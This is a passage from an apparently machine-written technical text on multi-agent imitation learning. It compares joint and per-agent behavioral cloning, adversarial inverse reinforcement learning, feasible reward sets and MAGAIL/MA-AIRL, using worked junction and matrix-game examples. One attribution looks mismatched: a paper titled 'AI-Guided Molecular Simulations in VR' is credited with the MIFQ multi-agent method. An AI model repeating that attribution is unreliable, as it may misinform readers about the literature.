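The bound takes ε as given, but a small ε is harder to reach with more agents because the number of joint actions is the product of the agents' individual action counts. Five agents with ten actions each have 10⁵ = 100,000 joint actions, compared with 50 individual actions in total. Ten such agents have ten billion joint actions and 100 individual ones.

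How much this matters depends on the expert. If the expert is deterministic, a single visit to a state reveals the joint action it always takes there, however many alternatives exist. For deterministic tabular policies that do not change over time, the guarantee of Foster and colleagues requires a number of demonstrations that grows with |S| · log|A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of joint actions. Since |A| is the product of the agents' individual action counts, log|A| is the sum of their logarithms. If every agent has the same number of actions, the data requirement therefore grows only in proportion to the number of agents. For five agents with ten actions each, log|A| is about 11.5, five times the value for one agent.

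Experts that randomize can be much harder to copy. Suppose each of the five agents picks one of its ten actions uniformly and independently, and the data contain 10,000 visits to the state in question. At most 10,000 of the joint table's 100,000 entries can then be nonzero, so about 90 percent of the action combinations never appear in the data, and the total variation distance between expert and clone is about 0.9. If the learner instead counts each agent's actions separately, every action appears about 1,000 times, and the distance between each agent's action distribution and its clone is only about 0.012.

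A distance of 0.9 overstates the likely loss of payoff, because the counts are an unbiased estimate of the expert's probabilities and their errors partly cancel for any one reward function. Foster and colleagues mention earlier work that used this fact to obtain fast average rates for experts that randomize, but only when the state and action sets are small. They also proved that such fast rates fail with constant probability, even in a small problem. In any case, the εH² guarantee is vacuous when ε is near 0.9.

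How hard it is for J-BC to learn from a randomizing expert depends on how many combinations the expert uses. The traffic light uses two of the four, and J-BC learns their probabilities about as easily as the bias of a coin. The example with 100,000 equally likely combinations is so hard for J-BC because the agents act independently, and in that case a joint table is unnecessary.

Function approximation can reduce the dependence on the number of joint actions if it is designed suitably. According to Viano and colleagues, methods whose features depend on all agents' actions scale exponentially with the number of players when applied to the tabular case, a problem known as the "curse of multi-agents". Their own method uses features of the state and one player's action, and treats the other players as part of the environment. A compromise is to score pairs of actions. Five agents with ten actions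 each form ten pairs with 100 combinations per pair, so a policy needs 1,000 scores per state instead of 100,000. For deterministic experts, Foster and colleagues' bound for linear policies of this kind grows with the number of features rather than the number of joint actions. Turning the scores into probabilities may still require a sum over all 100,000 joint actions.

### Cloning each agent separately

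The usual way around the joint table is to clone each agent on its own. For agent i, the learner keeps the shared state, ignores what the others did, and counts

π̂ᵢ(aᵢ | s) = N(s, aᵢ) / N(s)

Separately cloned agents draw their actions independently at deployment, so together they form a product policy. Cloning them separately is the same as J-BC restricted to product policies, because the log-likelihood of the data under a product policy is a sum with one term per agent, and each term can be maximized separately.

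If the expert is also a product policy, the agents' errors add up at worst. The proof replaces one agent at a time. With two agents, let p₁ and p₂ be the expert's distributions in some state and q₁ and q₂ the clones'. Then

p₁p₂ − q₁q₂ = (p₁ − q₁)p₂ + q₁(p₂ − q₂)

When we take absolute values and sum over all joint actions, the first term on the right contributes only agent 1's error and the second only agent 2's, because p₂ and q₁ each sum to 1. Repeating this argument for n agents bounds the joint distance by the sum of the individual distances. If each individual distance averages at most ε over the expert's states, the joint distance averages at most nε, and the earlier derivation gives a value gap of at most nεH².

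Bergerault and colleagues state this result for discounted games as

ValueGap(π) ≤ nε / (1−γ)²

Each factor of 1/(1−γ) replaces one H. Rewards here range from −1 to 1, which doubles the possible loss, but the error is the full sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, so the formula keeps the same form. In the discounted setting, theorists commonly assume that each recorded trajectory stops with probability 1−γ after every step. The average trajectory then has length 1/(1−γ), and steps appear in the data roughly in proportion to their discount weights.

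For five agents with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 5 · 0.001 · 100² = 50, five times the bound for a joint policy with the same ε. If the expert is deterministic and the clones err independently, summing their errors only slightly overestimates the joint error, since the sum is 0.005 and the probability that at least one clone is wrong is 0.00499. To bring the bound back to 10, each clone's error must fall to 0.0002.

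Even so, separate cloning usually needs far less data to copy independent agents who randomize. In the analysis of Freihaut and colleagues, the error of one player's table shrinks roughly as √(|S| · |A_max| / N), where |A_max| is the size of the largest individual action set. The same rate for a joint table would have 100,000 joint actions in place of 10 individual ones. The individual errors must be five times smaller than the joint error, which takes 25 times as many trajectories. By these rates, separate cloning still needs 400 times fewer trajectories than joint cloning, because 25 · 10 = 250 replaces 100,000. These are worst-case rates, and the advantage disappears if the expert uses only a few joint actions.

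### What happens to a shared coin

The sum of individual errors bounds the joint error only if the expert's agents choose independently in each state. The traffic light does not meet this condition. Even with unlimited data, separate cloning turns it into private coins:

| Joint action | Expert and J-BC | Independent clones |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes, driver 2 waits | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Driver 1 waits, driver 2 goes | 1/2 | 1/4 |
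| Both go | 0 | 1/4 |
| Both wait | 0 | 1/4 |

Each clone goes on half the mornings, as in the data, so its own error is zero. But the total variation distance between the cloned and demonstrated joint policies is 1/2, and each driver's expected payoff falls from H/2 to 0. More demonstrations cannot help, because cloning each driver separately discards the information about which actions occurred together. The improved bounds for log-loss cloning do not apply either, because the class of product policies does not contain the light's joint policy.

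For a correlated expert, the joint error of cloning each agent separately has two parts. The first is the distance between the expert's joint policy and the product of its agents' individual policies, which does not depend on the amount of data. The second is the estimation error, which is at most nε and shrinks with more data. Testing each clone separately detects only the estimation error.

A test on held-out data can detect the first part. It compares how much probability a fitted joint policy and separately fitted policies give to the joint actions that occurred. For the traffic light, the average log loss per morning is log 2 ≈ 0.69 with the joint policy and log 4 ≈ 1.39 with the separate ones. With unlimited data, this difference equals the mutual information between the drivers' actions given the state, which is zero only if they act independently. With many agents, the joint policy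 may be too hard to fit. Testing pairs of agents is easier, but it can miss dependence that appears only among three or more.

Sometimes the agents' actions are correlated because the recorded state is incomplete. If the data included the color of the light, each driver's action would follow from the state, and separate cloning would copy it exactly. Similarly, if two drivers take turns based on whether the date is odd or even, their actions seem to depend on a shared coin flip when the learner ignores the date, but each driver's behavior is deterministic once the state includes that information. Adding information to the state works only if the agents can observe it when they act.

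A learner can also model the agents' individual policies separately from the dependence between them. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Copulas*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021) observe that most models of multi-agent interaction assume independent decisions. They instead learn each agent's own distribution and then a copula, a function that describes only how the agents' random draws depend on one another. To imitate the traffic light, for example, a program could draw a number v uniformly between 0 and 1, give v to driver 1 and 1 − v to driver 2, and have each driver go if their number is below 1/2. Each driver then goes half the time, and exactly one goes on each draw. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the copula model predicted actions better than the existing methods it was compared with and generated trajectories close to the demonstrations.

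### Joint or separate cloning

The choice depends on whether the expert's agents act independently given the recorded state, and on whether something will coordinate them at deployment.

| Expert's agents, given the state | Mediator or shared random signal at deployment | No shared signal at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Clone separately | Clone separately |
| Correlated | Clone jointly, or use a copula if the joint table is too large | Add a signal, or expect a different joint behavior |

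If the agents comply, a shared source of randomness can replace the mediator. For example, two cars could each compute the same daily coin toss from the date and then carry out their own part of the resulting joint action. This is riskier when the agents have their own interests. A mediator's recommendations are private, but an agent that computes the whole joint action knows what everyone else will do and may find a profitable deviation it would otherwise have missed.

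If the agents will have no shared signal, J-BC offers no advantage over separate cloning in the tabular case. Each agent can only sample from its own marginal of the joint table. Summing the table's entries over the other agents' actions gives this marginal as N(s, aᵢ) / N(s), which is also the formula for separate cloning. At the junction, two cars that cannot coordinate will collide on a quarter of clean mornings, even if the joint policy they were given is perfect.

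The developer's goal can also determine whether to clone the agents separately. A developer who wants to measure the Nash gap needs a product policy, and separate cloning always produces one, as Bergerault and colleagues note. If the demonstrations come from a Nash equilibrium, separate cloning loses no correlation, as long as the recorded state includes everything the players condition their actions on.

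## Inverse reinforcement learning over joint policies

If the recorded drivers never collided, joint cloning has no examples of what to do after a collision. A developer with a simulator can run the learned policy, see where it goes wrong and correct it before deployment. Joint inverse reinforcement learning (J-IRL) works this way, and its bound on the value gap grows with H instead of H². J-IRL searches over reward functions, so it is easy to confuse with the harder task of inferring each agent's actual reward function.

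### A game between rewards and policies

J-IRL is the adversarial form of inverse reinforcement learning, run over joint policies. Tang and colleagues describe it as a zero-sum game between a reward player, who takes the discriminator's role, and a policy player, who trains the joint policy. Neither is an agent in the Markov game. For a function f that assigns a number to every state and joint action, write J(π, f) for its expected total over the H steps under policy π. The procedure is:

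1. Take the demonstrations, a class of joint policies and a class F of reward functions.
2. Start with any joint policy π₁.
3. In round n, choose the f in F that maximizes the expert's score minus the average score of the policies π₁ to πₙ, plus a regularization term that keeps f from jumping around between rounds. The expert's score comes from the demonstrations, the learner's from runs in the simulator.
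4. Treat the whole group as one agent whose action is the joint action, and use reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well on this f. Tang and colleagues use a version with a bonus for randomness. The result is πₙ₊₁.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for N rounds, then return the policy that does best on validation data.

Suppose the expert is the traffic light and π₁ has both drivers toss private coins. A reward that penalizes collisions distinguishes the expert from π₁, and reinforcement learning on that reward may produce a policy in which driver 1 always goes and driver 2 always waits. Under the expert, driver 2 goes on half the mornings, so the next reward favors mornings when driver 2 crosses alone, and the next policy may reverse the roles. After many rounds, each driver crosses alone about half the time across all the policies taken together, as under the light.

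The loop works because of a property of the reward player's updates. If they follow a no-regret algorithm, the rewards f₁, f₂, … separate the expert from the policies almost as well, on average, as the best fixed f would have done in hindsight. But πₙ₊₁ was trained on fₙ, so if the reinforcement learning succeeds and the expert belongs to the policy class, πₙ₊₁ scores at least as high on fₙ as the expert does. Therefore

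max_f (1/N) Σₙ [J(π_E, f) − J(πₙ₊₁, f)] ≤ (1/N) Σₙ [J(π_E, fₙ) − J(πₙ₊₁, fₙ)] + (regret)/N ≤ (regret)/N

and the right-hand side goes to zero as N grows. (The randomness bonus adds a small error.)

This guarantee covers the mixture of all the policies, where the group draws one at the start of each episode and follows it throughout, but step 5 keeps only one policy. If all agents share a single payoff, as Tang and colleagues assume in presenting the algorithm, at least one policy in the mixture does as well as the average. If the agents' interests conflict, there may be no policy in the mixture that does as well as the average for every agent. At the junction, a mixture of "driver 1 always goes" and "driver 2 always goes" gives each driver H/2, but either policy on its own gives one driver nothing and so has a value gap of H/2. A safer choice is a single policy, in this example the traffic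 light, that plays each joint action with the same probability as the mixture does in each state and at each step.

### The bound on the value gap

Let ε be the average mismatch per step under the worst reward in the class, so that the returned policy π satisfies

max_{f ∈ F} [J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)] ≤ εH

If agent i's true reward rᵢ is in F, it is one of the functions over which the maximum runs. Hence

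Jᵢ(π_E) − Jᵢ(π) = J(π_E, rᵢ) − J(π, rᵢ) ≤ εH

The same inequality holds for every agent whose reward is in F. If all the agents' rewards are in F, the value gap is at most εH. The rewards may differ between agents, and the bound doesn't require knowing which function in F is each agent's reward. The proof doesn't need the performance difference lemma, because the mismatch already accounts for what happens in the states the learner reaches.

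The bound can fail without the condition on F. Suppose F contained only functions of a single driver's own action. Each driver goes on half the mornings under both the traffic light and private coins, so the mismatch between the two would be zero, even though each driver loses H/2. If the condition holds only approximately, so that each agent's reward differs from some function in F by at most δ everywhere, the bound weakens to (ε + 2δ)H.

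If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, ε is the sum of |ρ_E(s, a) − ρ(s, a)| over all states and joint actions, so a small ε means matching the expert's whole occupancy measure. That takes many demonstrations when there are many joint actions. If the rewards are instead weighted sums of a few known features, such as travel time and fuel, the learner only has to match the expert's average for each feature. The fast rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for such rewards also applies to a team treated as one agent, because their theorem allows very general action spaces.

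### The same numbers as for cloning

| | J-BC | J-IRL |
|---|---|---|
| What ε measures | Distance from the expert's joint actions, in states the expert visits | Mismatch per step under the worst reward in F |
| Bound on the value gap | εH² | εH |
| H = 100, ε = 0.001 | 10 | 0.1 |
| H = 200, ε = 0.001 | 40 | 0.2 |

As with a single agent, the two ε's are different quantities, and 0.001 is much harder to reach in the right-hand column. The earlier network that copies the traffic light has a cloning error of 0.001 and spends an average of about 4.8 of 100 mornings in the dented state. If the reward is 1 for the expert's two orderly crossings in the clean state and −1 for everything else, the expert earns 100 and the network about 90.2. With a complete F, the network's ε under J-IRL is about 0.098, and its bound is 9.8. (The cloning bound is 20 here because the rewards range from −1 to 1.) To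 bring this ε down to 0.001, the network would have to cause collisions about a hundred times less often.

J-IRL adds a training signal about the mornings after a collision. With a complete F, the drivers can shrink the mismatch in this game only by preventing collisions, because nothing returns them to the clean state. If F contained only the drivers' actual rewards, they could also shrink it by learning to share the junction after a collision as they did before.

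These methods require an environment in which the group can fail safely, and a great deal of computation. Every round contains a reinforcement learning problem over joint actions, and five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions in every state. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that solving such problems repeatedly can make these methods inefficient. However, no round requires computing an equilibrium, because the whole group maximizes the same f.

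J-IRL is a good choice when the agents will comply, a simulator is available and cloned policies drift away from the demonstrations. It offers no comparable advantage when agents deviate. In that case, Tang and colleagues' bound on its regret gap is of the same order as the one for joint cloning.

### Recovering each agent's reward

The functions that J-IRL produces serve to distinguish the learner from the expert. The last one reveals little about anybody's preferences, because once the learner matches the expert, every f in F gives the two the same score. But some users need the preferences themselves. For example, a city that plans to rebuild the junction needs to predict how drivers will behave at the new one, and it can't get that directly from records of the old one.

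In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) ask which rewards could explain an observed Nash equilibrium. Their feasible reward set contains every combination of reward functions under which no agent could raise its value in any state by switching policies while the others keep theirs.

This set is very large. If the equilibrium is deterministic, it constrains an agent's rewards only for joint actions in which all the others play their observed actions. For five agents with ten actions each, that is 10 of the 100,000 entries in an agent's reward table for each state. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that the set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere.

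A game with two players and two actions shows what can go wrong. Suppose both players choose A in every recorded round. Both of these reward functions fit:

| Joint action | Cooperative reward | Competitive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses A, player 2 chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Player 1 chooses B, player 2 chooses A | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Both choose B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

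If a player switches to B alone, their payoff drops from 1 to 0 under the cooperative reward and from 0 to −1 under the competitive one. The players have good reason to stay with A in both cases, and more recordings of the same behavior would not help distinguish the two rewards.

The difference matters when someone uses the inferred reward to choose a policy. A developer who infers the cooperative reward would have both players choose B, which seems to double everyone's payoff. But if the competitive reward is correct, each player can then gain 1 per round by going back to A. Freihaut and Ramponi make a similar point with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by cooperating. If both hunt stag in the data, some feasible rewards make stag the best choice whatever the other player does, while others create new equilibria in which one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare.

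### Several equilibria with different payoffs

With a single agent, the feasible set also contains useless rewards, but a learner that finds the true reward and optimizes it does as well as the expert, because all optimal policies have the same value. In a game, the true rewards may not be enough, because equilibria can have different values. Suppose a solver computes an equilibrium from the drivers' exact rewards at the junction. It may return the policy in which driver 1 always goes, or the one in which the drivers flip private coins. Neither gives the drivers the same payoffs as the traffic light that produced the data.

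For this reason, Freihaut and Ramponi judge a recovered reward by the Nash gap of the policy it leads to, rather than by that policy's value. They also consider a stricter definition of feasibility, in which a reward must support every equilibrium of the original game, not just the observed one. This would remove many misleading rewards, but demonstrations usually show only one equilibrium, and finding even one is computationally intractable in general.

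The feasible set is also hard to estimate from a finite sample. If driver 2 always waits while driver 1 always goes, this shows only that driver 2 does not prefer going. If driver 2 goes on one morning in a million and this is an exact equilibrium, driver 2 must be indifferent between going and waiting, which is a far more restrictive condition. A realistic dataset looks the same in both cases. Barbara and colleagues prove that the set therefore cannot, in general, be learned from exact equilibria of one-shot games. It can be learned if every action a player uses has at least some minimum probability, and the number of samples needed then grows with the number of actions and the inverse square of the desired precision. The set can also be learned from approximate equilibria, but this takes more samples as the allowed deviation from equilibrium shrinks.

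For Markov games, Freihaut and Ramponi give an upper bound on the number of samples needed, under the favorable assumption that the learner can sample any state and joint action. The bound is proportional to the number of states, the number of joint actions and roughly H⁴. It therefore grows exponentially with the number of agents, as does the size of a joint table.

### What entropy regularization fixes

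One remedy is to assume that the experts are not perfectly rational. In an entropy-regularized game, each player maximizes its reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy, which makes better actions more likely but never certain. The resulting equilibrium is known as a quantal response equilibrium. In a one-shot game, if the players' policies are μ and ν, player 1's choices satisfy

λ · log[μ(A) / μ(B)] = Σ_b ν(b) · [r(A, b) − r(B, b)]

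The right-hand side is what player 1 gains on average by choosing A instead of B. How often a player picks each action therefore shows the strength of the preference as well as its direction. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, unless the players choose uniformly at random. With λ = 1, the two rewards in the table also lead to different behavior. Each player chooses A about 73 percent of the time under the competitive reward and about 20 percent of the time under the cooperative one.

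Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on regularization to make the equilibrium unique, so that a recovered reward leads to a single prediction. Regularization does this in two-player zero-sum games, but in other games uniqueness depends on the strength of the entropy regularization. With λ = 0.1, the cooperative game in the table has three equilibria: the players almost always choose A, almost always choose B, or choose A about 69 percent of the time.

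Even with a unique equilibrium, the data determine only averages of each player's reward over the other player's actions. Suppose the true reward is the competitive one and λ = 1, so each player chooses A 73 percent of the time. A cooperative reward that pays both players 1.37 when they both choose A, and nothing otherwise, would produce the same behavior, because the expected payoff of A is 0.73 · 1.37 ≈ 1. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the same limit applies in every state of a regularized Markov game.

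Additional assumptions about the game narrow the set of possible rewards. In their stag hunt, the true payoffs are 3 each for hunting stag together, 1 each for both hunting hare, and 0 otherwise. If the observer knows that the game is symmetric and how strongly each player randomizes, the two players' stag frequencies of 0.78 and 0.89 give two equations. From these, the observer can work out that stag beats hare by 3 against a stag hunter and that hare beats stag by 1 against a hare hunter, but can't determine the four payoffs themselves. In zero-sum games where the reward is a sum of one term per player, Freihaut and Ramponi can identify the terms up to a constant.

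*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for whether observed play determines the reward weights uniquely in regularized zero-sum games, where the rewards are weighted sums of d known features. If the players have m and n actions, their choice frequencies give m + n − 2 linear equations in the weights. The weights are unique exactly when these equations have rank d. A game with two actions per player gives two equations, which can determine at most two weights. Liao and colleagues extend the method to Markov games, and when the weights are not unique, they estimate the set of all weights that fit.

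### Changing the opponent

Observing a player against different opponents also gives more equations. If player 2 always chose B, player 1 would still choose A 73 percent of the time under the competitive reward, but only half the time under the cooperative reward of 1.37.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, turn this into a method for one-shot games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. They prove that watching one fixed pair of policies can leave the leader with a loss that no amount of data removes. If the leader instead chooses policies that make the follower's responses informative, the loss falls as 1/√K, where K is the number of interactions, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. In a simulation of rangers and poachers, their method roughly matched or beat the alternatives, including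 some that learned from samples of a known equilibrium. They say that extending the method to games with several states is still an open problem.

One kind of ambiguity remains no matter which opponents the players face. Under the competitive reward in the table, a player gains 1 by choosing A and loses 1 when the other player chooses A. If that loss becomes a gain of 1, the game is fully cooperative. Neither player's incentives change, because neither controls the other's action, so the two games produce the same behavior against every opponent. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of behavior, but it matters to a planner who wants to know whether both players would be better off switching from A to B. Each would lose 2 in the cooperative game and nothing in the competitive one.

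### MAGAIL and MA-AIRL

Most of this theory came after the algorithms. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) introduced MAGAIL, which extends the single-agent method GAIL to Markov games. Each agent has its own discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish that agent's recorded state-action pairs from the learner's. The discriminator's output serves as the reward for that agent's policy. Training stops when the discriminators can no longer distinguish the two, meaning that each agent's occupancy measure over states and its own actions matches the expert's.

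Song and colleagues' derivation of MAGAIL from inverse reinforcement learning assumes that each recovered reward leads to a unique equilibrium, and the junction game violates this assumption. The derivation also requires testing each learned policy while the other agents follow their expert policies. The learner cannot run the expert policies, so MAGAIL tests all the learned policies together. Song and colleagues prove that the expert policy is the solution to both versions if the entropy bonus is dropped. With the bonus, the two versions would differ because an agent's entropy depends on which states the other agents lead it to.

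MAGAIL has three variants. The centralized variant is for agents with a common reward and is close to J-IRL, the decentralized variant assumes nothing about how the rewards are related, and the third is for zero-sum games. In a task where a speaker must guide a listener to a landmark, centralized MAGAIL matched the expert's performance with 200 demonstrations, while behavioral cloning fell well short even with 400. In another test, walking robots carried a plank over rougher ground than in the ten demonstrations. Robots trained with behavioral cloning failed 39.8 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for those trained with centralized MAGAIL. All these tests measured payoffs. In the competitive tasks, the learned policies played only against policies from other imitation methods, so the results give little evidence of how much a best-responding opponent could gain.

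A successful MAGAIL discriminator gives every state-action pair a score of 0.5, so it contains no information about rewards. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduces MA-AIRL, which is designed to recover rewards as well as policies. It uses a new equilibrium concept, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. Agents take turns revising their actions, and each picks an action with probability proportional to exp(λ · payoff), given the others' current actions. A higher λ here means more rational agents. The equilibrium is the long-run distribution of joint actions. On a single morning at the junction with λ = 1, each orderly crossing has a probability of 37 percent and each of the other two outcomes has a probability of 13 percent. With λ = 3, these probabilities become 48 and 2 percent, which is close to the distribution under the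 traffic light.

Yu and colleagues assume that the expert plays the unique equilibrium of this kind. They fit rewards by maximizing the probability of each agent's action given the actions of the others, which avoids computing the joint distribution. The discriminator is exp(f) / (exp(f) + q), where q is the probability that the current policy gives the action. Because q is known, the learned f can be informative. It is the sum of a reward estimate and a "shaping" term γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state. Adding a shaping term to an agent's reward does not change the equilibria, so separating it from the reward estimate removes one source of ambiguity.

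In a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, the expert's average return was −43.2. MA-AIRL reached −47.5 and MAGAIL −52.8, while random behavior scored −391. In a competitive task, the average correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MAGAIL. These results are encouraging, but they come from small simulated tasks, and the rewards were compared on sampled trajectories. Separating out the shaping term does not reduce the ambiguity in the two-by-two game, which has no next state.

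### Work from 2024 to 2026

MA-AIRL is based on an equilibrium that can be correlated, but the algorithm trains a separate policy for each agent. *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* (2025) criticizes MAGAIL and MA-AIRL for failing to capture correlated behavior and attributes this to their independent discriminators. The separate policies are also an obstacle, no matter how good the discriminator is.

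Other work has tried to make training more stable and require less computation. *AI-Guided Molecular Simulations in VR* (2024) describes MIFQ, a method for cooperative teams that learns one value function per agent and combines them with a mixing network, which allows centralized training without a table of joint actions. It outperformed the baselines in several multi-agent environments, including a version of StarCraft. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists other methods based on MAGAIL and MA-AIRL that use attention to handle more agents or share parameters among them. For very large populations, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) replaces individual opponents with a distribution over the whole population. An equilibrium is then a policy and a distribution that are consistent with each other,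 and it approximates a Nash equilibrium when the population is large but finite.

Researchers who infer rewards from behavior have also begun to claim less about what they can recover. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for studying social behavior from recordings alone, looks for one set of rewards compatible with the data, without claiming that it is the true one. It tests whether these rewards make the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, given what each agent believes the others will do.

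Traffic simulation is one of the main applications. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), traces methods from PS-GAIL onward, which made adversarial imitation practical for many cars by sharing parameters among them. Later methods addressed particular failures. Symphony, for example, counters the tendency of simulated drivers to all behave alike by giving them distinct goals and searching over several possible continuations of a scene. According to the survey, the most fundamental remaining concern is counterfactual validity, meaning whether simulated drivers would still behave realistically if one car did something not in the data.

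## Where the single-agent argument fails: agents who deviate

The bounds for J-BC and J-IRL hold only while every agent complies. An agent that deviates can take the group to states that don't appear in the demonstrations.

### Three parts of the gain from deviating

Suppose agent i considers a deviation φᵢ from the learned policy π. Tang and colleagues split its gain into three parts by adding and subtracting two payoffs under the expert's policy:

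Jᵢ(φᵢ∘π) − Jᵢ(π) = [Jᵢ(φᵢ∘π) − Jᵢ(φᵢ∘π_E)] + [Jᵢ(φᵢ∘π_E) − Jᵢ(π_E)] + [Jᵢ(π_E) − Jᵢ(π)]

The first bracket is the difference between learner and expert while agent i deviates, the second is the agent's gain from deviating from the expert, and the third is its ordinary loss of payoff.

In the junction game, for example, the expert is the traffic light, which keeps working after a collision. The learner copies the light exactly in the clean state but has no data for the dented state, where it happens to always let driver 1 go and make driver 2 wait. If both drivers comply, they never collide, so each earns 50 over 100 mornings under either policy.

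Now suppose driver 1 ignores every red light. Under the expert's policy, driver 1 crosses alone or collides with equal probability each morning and earns 0 on average. Under the learned policy, driver 1 soon collides once and loses 1, but crosses alone on the other 99 mornings, for a total of 98.

| Part of driver 1's gain | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Learner against expert, with driver 1 deviating | 98 − 0 | 98 |
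| Gain from deviating from the expert | 0 − 50 | −50 |
| Ordinary loss of payoff | 50 − 50 | 0 |
| Total gain | 98 − 50 | 48 |

The learned policy is not an equilibrium of the game because driver 1 prefers the dented state and can bring it about alone, though the policy would be an equilibrium in either state if that state were the whole game.

Imitation controls only the third bracket. The second depends on the expert alone and is never positive if the expert is at equilibrium. The performance difference lemma bounds the first when applied to the two groups in which agent i deviates. In any state, applying the same deviation to two sets of recommendations cannot make the resulting joint actions differ more than the recommendations did. For rewards between 0 and 1, the first bracket is therefore at most ε′H², where ε′ is the learner's average error in the states the group visits when agent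 i deviates and the other agents follow the expert's policy.

Cloning, however, minimizes ε, the average error in the states the group visits when everyone complies. In the junction example, ε is 0. But if driver 1 runs red lights under the expert's policy, he spends about 98 of the 100 mornings in the dented state, where the total variation distance between learner and expert is 1/2, so ε′ is about 0.49.

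Taking the maximum over agents and deviations gives a general bound:

RegretGap(π) ≤ maxᵢ max_φᵢ [Jᵢ(φᵢ∘π) − Jᵢ(φᵢ∘π_E)] + ValueGap(π)

A learner that kept both terms on the right small would be safe against deviations. Keeping them small would require knowing what the expert would recommend in every state that a single agent could steer the group into.

A single agent doesn't have this problem. If it matches the expert exactly, it never enters an unfamiliar state, and no other agent can take it there.

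### A perfect copy with a regret of H − 2

How bad can the first bracket be when the other two are zero? Tang and colleagues answer this with a two-player game in which each agent has three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃. The states are numbered from s₀ to s₂ₕ₋₂, where the subscript stands for 2H − 2, and the group starts in s₀. In its simplest form, the game has these moves:

- From s₀, the group moves to s₁ if agent 1 plays a₂ and agent 2 plays a₁. Any other combination leads to s₂.
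- From s₁, the same combination leads to s₃, and any other leads to s₄.
- After that, actions have no effect. The group moves along the odd-numbered states (s₃, s₅, s₇ and so on) or along the even-numbered ones (s₄, s₆, s₈ and so on) until the game ends.

Both agents receive a reward of 1 in every odd-numbered state from s₃ onward and 0 everywhere else. The odd path gives each agent a total of H − 2, because its first two steps are in s₀ and s₁.

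The two policies differ in a single state:

| State | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Both play a₁ | Both play a₁ |
| s₁ | Both play a₃ | Both play a₁ |
| All others | Any actions | Same as the expert |

If every agent complies, both policies follow the even path s₀, s₂, s₄, … and take the same actions at each step. Both occupancy measures therefore put weight 1/H on each of the H pairs of state and joint action along this path, so the value gap is zero under any reward function.

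The expert's policy has no regret because no agent can gain by deviating alone. Agent 1 can take the group to s₁ by playing a₂ in s₀, but agent 2 then plays a₃, and the group moves to s₄ whatever agent 1 does. Agent 2 cannot reach s₁ alone, because that requires agent 1 to play a₂.

Under the learned policy, agent 2 plays a₁ in s₁. If agent 1 plays a₂ in both s₀ and s₁, the group goes from s₀ to s₁ to s₃ and then stays on the odd path. Agent 1 earns H − 2 instead of 0. With H = 100, the regret is 98, which is the highest payoff any agent can get in this game. In the three-part split, the first bracket is 98 and the others are zero.

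The demonstrations contain no information about s₁, so the learner could not have known to choose a₃ there, and a small change to the game would make any other choice fail too, including a₃. Whatever policy the learner picks, agent 2 must play at least one of its three actions in s₁ with probability 1/3 or more. In the version of the game where that action, combined with a₂ from agent 1, leads to s₃, agent 1 can earn at least (H − 2)/3 by deviating, or about 33 when H is 100. The expert in that version avoids the action in s₁, but its demonstrations are exactly the same. A cloned table that assigns equal probabilities in unvisited states has a regret of (H − 2)/3 in every version.

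More data would not help, because even infinitely many demonstrations would not include s₁. J-IRL would not help either, because no reward function can distinguish two policies with identical occupancy measures. The learner's behavior in s₁ is therefore still arbitrary when training ends.

### Who pays for a deviation

In this game, agent 1's deviation also helps agent 2. They share a reward, so both earn 98 instead of 0. The expert plays a poor equilibrium, in which both agents earn 0 but could earn 98 by changing their actions together. The learner's mistake in s₁ lets one agent start that change alone.

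A regret of 98 therefore means that an agent has a strong incentive to leave the learned policy, but leaving wouldn't necessarily harm anyone. It can still be a problem for a developer who had reasons to want the demonstrated behavior. For instance, a routing app may avoid a street because there is a school on it, which the drivers' own rewards don't account for.

In the junction example, the incentive to deviate is smaller, but driver 2's payoff falls from 50 to −1 if driver 1 runs every red light under the learned policy. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to compute the other agents' payoffs when one agent deviates, because neither the regret nor the value gap includes them.

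### A zero-sum game where the opponent loses

Freihaut and colleagues used a zero-sum game, in which any gain from deviating comes at the opponent's expense, to prove a stronger impossibility result. Their game is discounted and works with three or more actions. The version below has a finite horizon and gives each player three actions.

In s₀, the expert's pair of actions leads onto a path where all rewards are 0. If either player does anything else, they go to s₁, where each player has one safe action. If at least one of them plays it, all later rewards are 0. If neither does, one player pays the other 1 at every remaining step. When a₃ and b₃ are the safe actions, the outcomes in s₁ are:

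| | Player 2: b₁ | Player 2: b₂ | Player 2: b₃ (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: a₁ | Player 1 pays | Player 1 pays | 0 |
| Player 1: a₂ | Player 2 pays | Player 1 pays | 0 |
| Player 1: a₃ (safe) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

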